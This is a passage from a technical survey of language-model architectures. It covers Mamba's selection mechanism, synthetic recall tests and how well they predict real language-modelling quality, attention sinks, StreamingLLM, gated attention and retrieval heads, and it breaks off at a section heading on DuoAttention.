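Gu and Dao motivated selection with two tasks. In selective copying, a model reads 4,096 tokens and must reproduce the 16 that carry data, which are randomly spaced among noise tokens. If the data were always at the same positions, a filter with the right delay could copy it without regard to content. The table gives accuracy for different sequence layers inside different architectures. S6 is Gu and Dao's name for an SSM with selection.

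| Sequence layer | No gates | H3 architecture | Mamba architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 18.3 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| Hyena | not tested | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| S6 | 97.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

Adding gates to S4 raised accuracy from 18% to 57%, while adding selection instead, without any gates, raised it to 97%. This undermines part of the H3 and Hyena designers' explanation of their layers, which was that multiplication by gates supplied the missing dependence on content. But the result has little to do with induction heads. Gu and Dao note that the task had already appeared in 2019, under the name "denoising".

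Their other task does come from interpretability. They trained two-layer models on the induction-head task with sequences of 256 tokens and a vocabulary of 16, and tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. Mamba was perfectly accurate at every length, up to about 4,000 times the training length. No other model stayed accurate beyond twice the training length. At 1,024 tokens, the best attention model scored 67.6%, Hyena 44.1% and H3 39.5%. At 16,384, all of them were near the 6% expected from guessing, and memory limits prevented testing the attention models on longer sequences.

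All the attention models scored 100% at the training length, so they had learned the task. They differed only in how they represented positions, yet their accuracy at 512 tokens ranged from 58.6% to 99.6%. At least part of their failure on longer sequences therefore comes from unfamiliar positions, a known weakness that developers address separately.

Mamba's result shows that it can retain one token across a million-token sequence, but the test doesn't measure whether it can remember thousands of different facts from a sequence that long. The task requires it to store one token and ignore everything until the marker returns, so a long sequence needs no more storage than a short one. The hard part is ignoring the other tokens almost perfectly. With the simple gate above, keeping half of a stored token's strength over a million steps requires g to average less than about 0.0000007. Mamba managed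 something equivalent, which is a real achievement for a recurrent layer.

The experiment also differs from the Hyena paper's test at 131,000 tokens. Poli and colleagues trained a new model at each length, whereas Gu and Dao trained at one length and tested at others. Hyena's near-perfect score in the first experiment is therefore compatible with its sharp drop in accuracy in the second.

### What selection gained on real text

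The strongest evidence for selection comes from ordinary language modelling. Gu and Dao trained models of about 350 million parameters and changed one component at a time. In the H3 architecture, three kinds of layer without selection gave perplexities between 10.24 and 10.34, while S6, which has selection, gave 8.95. In the Mamba architecture, the layers without selection gave between 10.54 and 10.75, and S6 gave 8.69.

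A further comparison separated the three parameters that depend on the input:

| Parameters computed from the input | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| B only | 10.15 |
| C only | 9.98 |
| Δ only | 9.81 |
| Δ, B and C | 8.71 |

Δ, the parameter that gates the memory, helped most on its own. A larger state helped too, but mainly in combination with selection, which lets the input determine what the layer stores. Increasing the state from 1 to 16 numbers per channel lowered perplexity by 1.02 when B and C depended on the input and by 0.07 when they didn't.

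Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and language tasks. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, averaged 59.1% at 2.8 billion parameters and 61.7% at 6.9 billion. Mamba also generated text four to five times as fast as a transformer of similar size. But Mamba and Pythia were both trained with a context of 2,048 tokens, so these results don't show how well either handles long texts. The paper's evidence that Mamba benefits from a context of a million tokens comes from DNA and audio. On human DNA, a Mamba model with about 1.4 million parameters made better predictions as the context grew to a million tokens, while a Hyena model's predictions got worse. Gu and Dao list larger language models as untested.

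These ablations use no synthetic task, and they establish that selection works. Anyone who had tried it in a 350-million-parameter model would have seen perplexity improve. It is less clear whether anyone would have tried it without the synthetic tasks. Gu and Dao write that they built on intuition from selective copying and induction heads, but they took the specific form of Δ from the gates of recurrent networks, so there were at least two routes to the idea.

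The small tests did let researchers try ideas with far less computation. Mamba's induction model had 74,000 parameters and trained on about 420 million tokens, while each model in the perplexity comparisons had some 370 million parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens. If computation is roughly measured by multiplying parameters by tokens, one language-model run took about as much computation as 80,000 runs of the induction test. A team that can discard weak designs this quickly can search through many more of them, provided that the designs that do well on the test also do well on real text.

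## Whether small recall tests predict the quality of language models

Small recall tests are useful only if their results carry over to real language models, and the first thorough check was discouraging. H3 and Hyena had scored close to 100% on associative recall, but *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found that such models still predicted text worse than transformers, mainly because they were bad at recall. The team included Michael Poli, the lead author of the Hyena paper, so the criticism came partly from people who had relied on the test.

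### Where the perplexity gap comes from

Arora and colleagues trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, using five kinds of sequence layer. They then divided held-out text into recall tokens and all other tokens. A recall token completes a pair of adjacent tokens that has already appeared in the same text and that occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. If a text mentions "Tim Rice" twice, the second "Rice" is a recall token. The limit excludes common pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorise. Recall tokens are therefore the ones an induction head is good at predicting. They made up 6.4% of the text.

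The table shows perplexity for the models with 125 to 169 million parameters. The last row is a convolution without gates.

| Layer | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |
| Ungated convolution | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 |

The team calculated how much of a gap comes from recall by multiplying the difference in loss on recall tokens by those tokens' share of the text, then dividing by the overall difference in loss. Hyena's loss on recall tokens was 0.84 nats higher than the transformer's, and these tokens made up 6.4% of the text. Recall therefore contributed about 0.054 nats (0.84 × 6.4%), which accounts for all of Hyena's overall gap of about 0.05 nats. On the other tokens, Hyena did slightly better than the transformer.

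On average, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap, with shares ranging from 40% for the ungated convolution to 100% for several gated models. These percentages are rough. For the Hyena model with 358 million parameters, the published share is 98%, but applying the same formula to the published perplexities gives about 65%. The overall pattern is still hard to dismiss, because a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while a Hyena model twenty times its size had 3.43.

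The team also tried to close the gap by repairing recall alone. They built a simple gated convolution called BaseConv, added attention to three of its layers, and varied which tokens could use it. These are the results for the smaller models:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| BaseConv | 12.90 | 8.68 | 13.29 |
| + attention at random tokens | 12.13 | 5.33 | 12.83 |
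| + attention at tokens seen earlier in the text | 11.06 | 2.70 | 12.19 |
| + attention at tokens chosen by a learned rule | 11.06 | 3.20 | 12.14 |
| + attention at every token | 9.57 | 2.01 | 10.76 |

BaseConv almost caught up with the transformer when it had attention only at repeated tokens, but attention at random tokens helped much less. This is better evidence than the split by token type, because the team changed the model's ability to recall and perplexity improved as a result. But the hybrids had about 30% more parameters than the transformer. Attention at every token also improved predictions for much more than the recall tokens, so attention must contribute something that this measure of recall misses.

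### A recall test closer to real text

Arora and colleagues attributed Hyena's success on the earlier tests to the tests' design. Each sequence contained only one query, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. A model whose vectors have 64 or more dimensions can give every token in such a vocabulary its own dimension.

The team's replacement, multi-query associative recall, requires the model to recall several values in one sequence. Given "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" followed by the keys A, C, F, E and B, the model must return 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, and the distance between a key and its repetition varies.

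Two-layer models with attention solved this task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens using vectors of only 64 dimensions. H3, Hyena and RWKV needed vectors whose dimension grew at least in proportion to the sequence length. Their filters weight tokens by distance, which is inefficient when the distance to the matching token is unpredictable.

Attention therefore does better than gated convolutions on the new test, as it does on real text. However, the team designed the test after seeing the results on real text. Using such tests to identify good architectures in advance would be a better check of their value.

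### Predicting the results of larger models

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the quality of language models with six small tasks, a method they called mechanistic architecture design. Three of the tasks are versions of multi-query recall: a plain one, one whose keys and values can span up to three tokens, and one with noise between the pairs. The fourth is selective copying. In the fifth, compression, a model must squeeze a sequence into one vector from which an MLP can recover each token. The team based this task on an interpretability finding that early layers gather information spread over several tokens into one. In the sixth, memorisation, the model has to learn a fixed list of pairs during training.

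The researchers tested 21 small architectures, each with two blocks. Because a larger state makes recall easier, they gave all the architectures without attention the same total state of 4,096 numbers. They also varied the difficulty of each task and kept the best of six training settings. Then they trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to estimate each architecture's compute-optimal perplexity, which is the lowest perplexity it can reach using a given amount of training computation and the best balance between model size and training data.

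Across a series of improved versions of Hyena, the average score on the small tasks correlated linearly with compute-optimal perplexity at every budget. The versions added larger heads, some attention layers, and components that use only part of their parameters for each token. Scores on the memorisation task showed no such correlation, perhaps because they were almost the same across the architectures.

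Hybrids also scored 8.1% higher on average in the small tests than architectures with one kind of sequence layer. In the language models, hybrids with attention in a quarter of their sequence layers did best, and the best new designs lowered perplexity by up to 20% for the same computation. These results are useful to designers, although Fu and colleagues had already shown that hybrids work well.

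The correlation is strongest among relatives of Hyena, and Poli and colleagues acknowledge more noise when they compare different classes of architecture. Their separate check on Mamba compared only the original with one hybrid, so it shows little more than that the hybrid did better on both measures. The ranking also depended on how they represented text. When they trained models on individual bytes instead of tokens, attention-based models did significantly worse than the alternatives, including some without attention. Because the small tasks give each architecture only one score, they cannot predict both rankings.

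### How much a fixed-size state can hold

Some recall failures are unavoidable because the model's state is too small to store the list. Suppose a model reads 1,000 values, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 8,192, and must reproduce them all. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, each value takes 13 bits and the list takes 13,000. A state of 12,990 bits has at most 2¹²⁹⁹⁰ settings, but there are 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. Each setting leads to one answer, so the model can be right for at most one list in 1,024, regardless of training.

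Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the general version. If a model's state can take |S| values and it must copy L random tokens from an alphabet of size D, its probability of error is greater than

1 − |S| / Dᴸ

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, proved a similar limit for multi-query recall. If the numbers in the state stay within fixed bounds, the state's size in bits must grow at least in proportion to sequence length. They also proved that an idealised gated convolution with fixed filters needs more layers as the code for each token gets longer, whereas attention can solve the task with a constant number of layers.

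Transformers avoid the limit by using a memory that grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that finds the earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copies what followed, much like an induction head that matches several tokens instead of one. It can copy random strings whose length is exponential in its number of heads. Its working memory still grows roughly in proportion to the string, which is close to the theoretical minimum.

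The limit applies to exact recall of random material when the model isn't told in advance which part it will need. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a short string to look up, either before or after the text that contained it. On texts longer than those it was trained on, Mamba did badly when the string came after the text but generalised perfectly when the string came first, because it then had to retain only the match.

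For texts of moderate length, language models have far more state than the limit requires. The 13,000 bits in the example fit into about 813 numbers at 16 bits each, but trained layers use their memory much less efficiently than that. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) found that linear attention with S numbers in its state could recall about S/32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192. At that rate, 1,000 pairs need about 32,000 numbers, which is about 40 times the minimum. A recurrent model can therefore run short of usable memory on tasks well within the theorem's limit.

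### Near-equal perplexity can hide poor recall

Arora and colleagues measured the trade-off between memory and recall. They trained models on sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs, then tested them on 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Within each type of layer, a larger state almost always improved recall. At equal state size, Mamba did better than the other existing recurrent designs, while H3 and Hyena did much worse.

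Their own design, Based, combines linear attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over a short window, such as the last 64 tokens. Linear attention carries information from far back, while the window allows precise comparisons between nearby tokens. The table compares models with about 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens. FDA and SWDE test whether a model can extract facts from documents, and the last column gives the average score on common-sense tasks with short texts.

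| Model | Perplexity | FDA (%) | SWDE (%) | Common-sense tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73.2 | 42.0 | 47.6 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 46.7 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 12.9 | 25.9 | 46.8 |

Mamba's perplexity was only 3% higher than the transformer's, and it scored less than one point lower on common-sense tasks. But it extracted the right fact from FDA documents 13% of the time, compared with 73% for the transformer. Tokens that require recall make up such a small part of ordinary text that even a serious weakness in recall barely affects perplexity. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about long contracts would learn more from a recall test than from a more precise perplexity score.

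The small test was less reliable for closer comparisons. It ranked Based above Mamba, and Based did better on both extraction tasks, FDA and SWDE, at 1.3 billion parameters. At about 360 million parameters, Based still led on FDA, but Mamba led on SWDE by 25.6% to 22.8%.

Jelassi and colleagues found the same weakness in existing pretrained models. Mamba generally had slightly better perplexity than Pythia transformers of similar size, yet the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, copied natural text far better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. The Pythia model also did better at finding a phone number in a list of 70 or more entries. In principle, the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their states to store the texts, so the memory limit alone cannot explain why they had not learned to use that capacity for copying.

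### Failures caused by training settings

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, examined whether researchers had mistaken badly trained models for incapable ones. They focused on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's parameters. *Zoology* had tried four learning rates per architecture. Okpekpe and Orvieto searched more finely, with more than 3,000 training runs in total.

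Attention learned multi-query recall at a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly in a narrow range, which a search over four values can miss. With careful tuning, a two-layer Mamba solved the task even when the sequence was much longer than the dimension of its vectors. Hyena also improved, but still did worse than attention when its vectors were small.

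Mamba's failures on this test were thus largely due to optimisation, while Hyena's were at least partly due to its design, which fits the theory about fixed filters. The main conclusion of *Zoology* about gated convolutions still holds, since its original experiments did not include Mamba.

How a researcher enlarges a model can matter just as much. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained three versions of Mamba to copy text:

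| Layers | Vector dimension | Parameters | Copying accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16 |
| 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100 |

A transformer with 150 million parameters also scored 100%. A researcher who matched the transformer's size by adding layers to Mamba would conclude that Mamba can hardly copy at all, while one who widened Mamba's layers would find no difference between the two models.

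Transformers, by contrast, do better with a second layer. With only one layer, attention scored 2% on multi-query recall, which is expected if it needs two layers to build an induction circuit. Adding a short convolution before the attention layer, which lets each position use information from its neighbours, raised the score to 99%. One layer of Mamba also scored 99%. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) reports a similar difference on a harder variant, in which each sequence contains four separate lists of 32 pairs. Most recurrent models nearly solved it with one layer once their state was large enough, while the transformer needed two.

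Okpekpe and Orvieto concluded that the two kinds of model differ mainly in how easily they learn, rather than in what they can express. Their experiments support this for Mamba on tasks that fit in its state, but the tasks were all synthetic, and a state can still store only a limited amount. Ease of learning also depends partly on design. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that can overwrite what it stored under a key, trained almost as reliably as attention.

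### Recall that ordinary training does not teach

Lindqvist and Orvieto extended the question to language models. They trained a single layer only on recall, giving it the same state size as a layer in their 340-million-parameter models, about 130,000 numbers. With DeltaNet, the layer retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of about 16,000 tokens. Their language models were trained with a context of 4,096 tokens, so memory capacity was plainly not the obstacle at that length.

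Yet a DeltaNet language model made little use of this capacity after ordinary training. When a passage of 2,048 tokens appeared twice, the model correctly predicted 56% of the tokens in the second copy, while a comparable transformer predicted 95%. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, the first copy barely improved DeltaNet's predictions. Further training on copying, with no change to the architecture, raised its accuracy at that length to 99.8%. The same training reduced its accuracy on text it had not seen before from 49% to 22%.

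A milder treatment worked better. During the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated some sentences within each text and gave more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with distant context. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four kinds of linear attention. Perplexity rose by 2.0 points on two standard text collections.

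Ordinary text may offer too little practice at recall. In the educational web pages that Lindqvist and Orvieto used, only 1.7% of tokens were recall tokens, compared with 6.4% in *Zoology*. They attribute part of the difference to the choice of texts and how each model splits them into tokens.

Their results also limit how far the 82% figure applies. DeltaNet's loss was 0.18 nats higher than the transformer's on recall tokens and 0.04 higher on the rest. Recall tokens were so rare that, by the *Zoology* formula, they accounted for only about 7% of DeltaNet's overall gap. For Gated Linear Attention, another of the four designs, the share was about 16%. By 2026, a recurrent model of this size could match a transformer's average loss without matching its recall. Kimi Delta Attention, the strongest of the four, had a slightly lower overall loss than the transformer but did worse on recall tokens.

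### A few heads that carry retrieval

Evidence from large pretrained models is another reason to take recall seriously. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), Bick, Xing and Gu (a coauthor of the Mamba paper) studied how transformers and SSMs retrieve information from their context. Their main case was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which a model must answer each question with a letter.

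They found that two kinds of head work together in what they call the gather-and-aggregate mechanism. A gather head condenses each answer option into the vector of its last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head combines these vectors and gives the most weight to the one for the correct answer.

To see how much depended on retrieval, the researchers removed the final layers of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving about 4 billion parameters, and kept only one attention head in each of the last two remaining layers. The model still scored 66% on MMLU. When they disabled either of those two heads, the score fell to about 25%, the same as guessing. Its average on tests of factual and common-sense knowledge stayed at 39% throughout. Much of the apparent difference in knowledge between transformers and SSMs could therefore be a difference in retrieval.

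SSMs developed the same mechanism, but they spread their weight more smoothly across tokens and needed more heads. In hybrids, attention layers took over the aggregate role. Replacing a single gather or aggregate head in a trained SSM with attention raised its MMLU score more than adding attention anywhere else did. This helps explain why hybrids need so few attention layers.

Studying small models may not show how large ones retrieve information. One team trained models with up to three layers on synthetic tasks and concluded that transformers and SSMs use different mechanisms. Bick and colleagues later found the same mechanism in both kinds of pretrained model, and they attribute the disagreement to the difference between toy and natural settings.

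### Which inferences hold

The safest inference from a small recall test is that, for a given type of layer, a larger state allows more recall. Several teams found this with different tasks and designs. Rankings between types of layer are less reliable. In *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026), the ranking on multi-query recall changed with model size. Gated DeltaNet did best with vectors of 64 and 128 dimensions, while the paper's own design did best with 256. The best design in a small test may therefore not be the best in a model with billions of parameters.

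A high score on a small recall test shows that a layer can learn recall when its training rewards little else. A language model with that layer may still fail to learn recall from ordinary text, as DeltaNet's poor copying shows. A low score is evidence against an architecture only if the researchers tried closely spaced learning rates and made the model wide enough. Otherwise they may discard a good architecture because of poor settings.

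Poor recall predicts trouble with extracting facts from documents, even when perplexity looks fine, and it does so most reliably when the question repeats the document's wording. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answers in documents from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, so that a model could not rely on what it had memorised. The transformer gave the new answer to the original question 16.4% of the time, and Kimi Delta Attention did so 14.4% of the time. When the prompt was instead the four words just before the answer in the document, they gave it 73.8% and 60.3% of the time. A test built on exact matches measures recall when the wording is repeated, but not how well a model connects a question to a passage that uses different words.

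Model designers still use multi-query recall, often in harder forms. *DART* (2026) puts the pairs first and fills the unused positions among the later queries with random tokens instead of zeros, so the sequence looks more like dense text. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) reports a lead over Mamba-2 of almost 26 percentage points on multi-query recall, which grows with the number of pairs. Such a lead is a good reason to train a language model with the new layer and measure its recall on real documents, but it is weak evidence about perplexity, because even a large improvement on the 2 to 6% of tokens that need exact recall can leave the average over all tokens almost unchanged.

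## Long-context methods drawn from the study of trained transformers

H3, Hyena and Mamba replace attention with layers that need less memory. Other researchers kept the transformer and searched trained models for parts of the attention computation that they could change or leave out. They found that many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of a text, whatever that token is, and that only a small share of heads copy information from far back in the text. Both findings have led to methods that use fewer computing resources to process long texts.

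### Why heads attend to the first token

A head that matches closing brackets to opening ones has nothing useful to copy when the text contains no brackets. It still has to distribute its full attention over the available tokens, because softmax weights must add up to one. It can do this harmlessly by putting nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which makes the head's output close to zero too. A token that receives a lot of attention although its content matters little is called an attention sink. The first token usually takes this role, because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has unusually short value vectors and that its keys lie apart from those of other tokens.

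Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across attention sinks while investigating a failure of window attention. They wanted chatbots to run for days without filling up their memory. Window attention was the obvious approach because it keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, so the KV cache stops growing. But on a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B with a 1,024-token window had a perplexity of 5,158, which made it useless. Keeping the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered perplexity to 5.40, with a cache of the same size.

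The softmax formula explains the collapse. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token and spreads the other 10% over the rest. If the software deletes the first token from the cache, the remaining weights must still add up to one, so each becomes ten times as large. A head that contributed almost nothing now adds a large, irrelevant vector, and this happens in many layers at once. The content of the deleted tokens hardly matters, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when the team replaced the first four tokens with line breaks.

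Researchers still disagree about why models learn sinks. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing, in which attention blends too much information between tokens as it passes through the layers. This is compatible with the first explanation, since a head with almost no output adds very little to the mixing. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's processing of the position code, and the structure of the keys. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of these components, so no single mechanism produces all sinks. Keeping the first tokens works whatever causes the sink, so engineers could use the observation without resolving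 the disagreement.

### StreamingLLM

Xiao and colleagues used the observation to develop a method called StreamingLLM. It caches the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones, and numbers them by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 of the text, the model treats them as positions 0 to 6. The distances between positions therefore never exceed those in training, and the model needs no retraining. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens of concatenated books in four model families. The method was up to 22 times as fast per token as the only alternative with acceptable quality, which recomputes the whole window for each new token.

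Models vary in how much they depend on the first tokens. Without them, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360. Keeping one reduced this to 11.88, and keeping four reduced it to 9.59. Falcon-7B's perplexity fell only from 17.90 to 12.12, and keeping one token was enough to achieve this. Xiao and colleagues suspect that many models spread the sink over several tokens because their training texts did not all begin with the same token.

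StreamingLLM does not lengthen the text a model can use. After 4 million tokens, the model has access to only the first four and the latest one or two thousand. Xiao and colleagues write that the method works "without extending the LLMs' context length". Their tests stayed within this limit. In one, the model answered a question after every ten lines, and the answer was always twenty lines back. In another, where no question depended on an earlier one, Llama-2-70B answered a continuous stream of science questions with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 91.3% when given each question separately and 0.1% with plain window attention.

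A larger cache did not reliably help either. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 9.08 with 2,048 tokens in the cache to 9.59 with 4,096. StreamingLLM can therefore keep a long session running, but it can't help a model answer questions about a long contract.

### Learned sinks

If heads need somewhere to put unused weight, a developer can build it into the model. One way is to add a term to the denominator of the softmax:

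wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σₖ exp(aₖ))

Here aⱼ is the score of token j, wⱼ is its weight, and s is a number that each head learns in training. The share of the weight that corresponds to exp(s) in the denominator goes to no token. If a head attends over 128 tokens that all have a score of 0, and s is 7, the tokens together receive 128 / (128 + 1,097), or about 10% of the weight. With ordinary softmax they would receive all of it.

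In 2023, Evan Miller proposed the version with s fixed at 0 and called it softmax-off-by-one. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with it and found that the model still relied on the first tokens. They also trained one with a learnable extra token at the start of every text. With this token and the recent ones in its cache, the model had a perplexity of 18.01, and adding more first tokens didn't improve it. A standard model reached 18.49 when it kept one first token and 18.05 when it kept two. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which GPT-2 received an extra key and value vector in each head and most of the attention moved to them.

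OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models in which every attention head has a learned term, s, in the denominator of its softmax. The models' layers alternate between full attention and windows of 128 tokens. Far into a text, a head in a window layer cannot attend to the first token, so it particularly needs another attention sink, which s provides.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) provides the clearest test of this design. The company trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, some with full attention in every layer and others mixing full attention with short windows. The BBH benchmark tests reasoning, and GSM8K and MATH test mathematics.

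| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mixed, 128-token windows, no sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mixed, 128-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

The learned sink recovered all the performance lost to the windows on four of the five tests and made no difference on GSM8K. On long texts, the mixed model with the sink matched full attention on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, at 32,000 tokens (89.4 for both). It did slightly better on MRCR, another long-context test (34.4 against 32.5). Xiaomi's long-context comparison includes no mixed model without the sink, so the sink's own benefit on long texts is inferred from the results on short ones. Even with the sink, the model did worse than full attention when its windows were 512 tokens long, scoring 84.7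 on RULER and only 19.6 on MRCR.

The memory savings come from short attention windows, which the sink makes good enough to use in most layers. The released MiMo-V2-Flash uses them in 39 of its 48 layers, and Xiaomi reports that this reduces the KV cache nearly sixfold.

The learned sink used in gpt-oss has not helped every developer. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial in which it brought no clear or consistent improvement in perplexity, and the developers left it out. In some heads it absorbed most of the spare attention weight, while in others the first token remained the main sink. MiniMax's heads could often still reach the first token, which may be why the learned sink helped so little. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests another possible reason. A first token has a value vector, which a head can use to add a constant to its output, but the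 gpt-oss sink has none. The gpt-oss models may therefore still use their first token for that purpose.

### Gated attention

A learned sink has the same effect as multiplying a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. If Z stands for Σₖ exp(aₖ), the output with the sink equals the ordinary output times Z / (exp(s) + Z). In the example above, the factor is about 0.10. Gated attention computes such a factor directly from the current token's vector X:

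Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's ordinary output, W contains trained parameters, and σ keeps the gate between 0 and 1, as in Mamba. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants to find out why gates help and whether they make training more stable. The team was mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group. The table shows models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens.

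| Gate on the heads' output | Attention on first token (%) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate gate for every number in the output | 4.8 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 7.3 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate values shared by all heads | 30.1 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Gate that never closes below one half | 45.1 | 5.900 | 60.05 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4 | 5.917 | 59.02 |

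A gate that can close for a particular head and token removes most of the sink, but this cannot be the main reason perplexity improves. Sharing gate values between heads preserved 85% of the improvement, even though 30% of the attention still went to the first token. A gate whose values never fell below one half left the sink almost intact and still gave nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the effect to a weakness in standard attention. Each head applies one linear map to produce its values and another to produce its output, and together these are equivalent to a single linear map. A gate between them lets the layer compute more. One gate per head adds 1.6 million parameters, whereas adding 201 million parameters in extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

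For long texts, the results depend on how developers extend the context. Qiu and colleagues first trained a gated and an ungated model further on texts of 32,000 tokens. On RULER at that length, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5. They then extended both to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the position encoding without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The extension also lowered the scores at 32,000 tokens, to 72.9 for the gated model and 37.9 for the ungated one.

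The team hypothesizes that sinks rely on the position code and break when it changes, whereas gates work from content, but it acknowledges having no rigorous theory of this. The near-tie after training at 32,000 tokens suggests that the gates' advantage would shrink if developers trained at the longer length instead of only rescaling. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that this evidence covers dense softmax attention up to 128,000 tokens, whereas developers now deploy different architectures at greater lengths.

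*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, compares the two remedies directly. StepFun trained a 100-billion-parameter model with 512-token windows in three quarters of its attention layers, once with fixed sink tokens and once with one gate per head. It describes the gate as a sink that depends on the input. The gated version did better on all six tests, averaging 64.4 against 62.5. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning and code in short texts, so the results favour gates in general but don't show an advantage on long texts.

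### Retrieval heads

Window layers do little harm to a model's performance because most heads rarely use distant tokens, but a model that answers questions about a long document must have some heads that do. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. The test hides a sentence, such as a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the sentence answers.

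As the model wrote its answer, Wu and colleagues checked which input token each head gave the most weight to. If that token was in the needle and matched the one the model was writing, the head had copied it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies this way, so a head that copies 9 out of 10 tokens scores 0.9. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1.

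Only about 3 to 6% of heads passed this threshold in four model families of different sizes, and 45 to 73% never copied anything. Further training for chat or longer contexts hardly changed which heads did the copying. The scores of a base model's heads correlated above 0.8 with those of the models trained from it. Extending a model's context therefore seems to extend the reach of heads that already exist.

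The researchers then disabled heads and repeated the test. Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score below 50 out of 100, while disabling random heads had a much weaker effect. When only the strongest heads were off, models tended to retrieve part of the needle, for example mentioning the sandwich but not the park. When more were off, they made up fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. During these failures, the remaining retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. One would expect this of an attention sink, since a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token matches.

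Disabling retrieval heads also hurt performance on tasks other than finding the hidden sentence. On questions about recent news articles, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score fell by up to 23.1%. The model also did worse on reasoning tests when it wrote out its steps, because it missed details in the question. Disabling the heads made little difference when the model answered immediately, because it then relied mainly on what it had memorised.

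The method identifies heads that copy words exactly. A head that finds the right passage and passes on its meaning could score zero, so the 5% figure probably underestimates the share of heads that use distant text.

### DuoAttention

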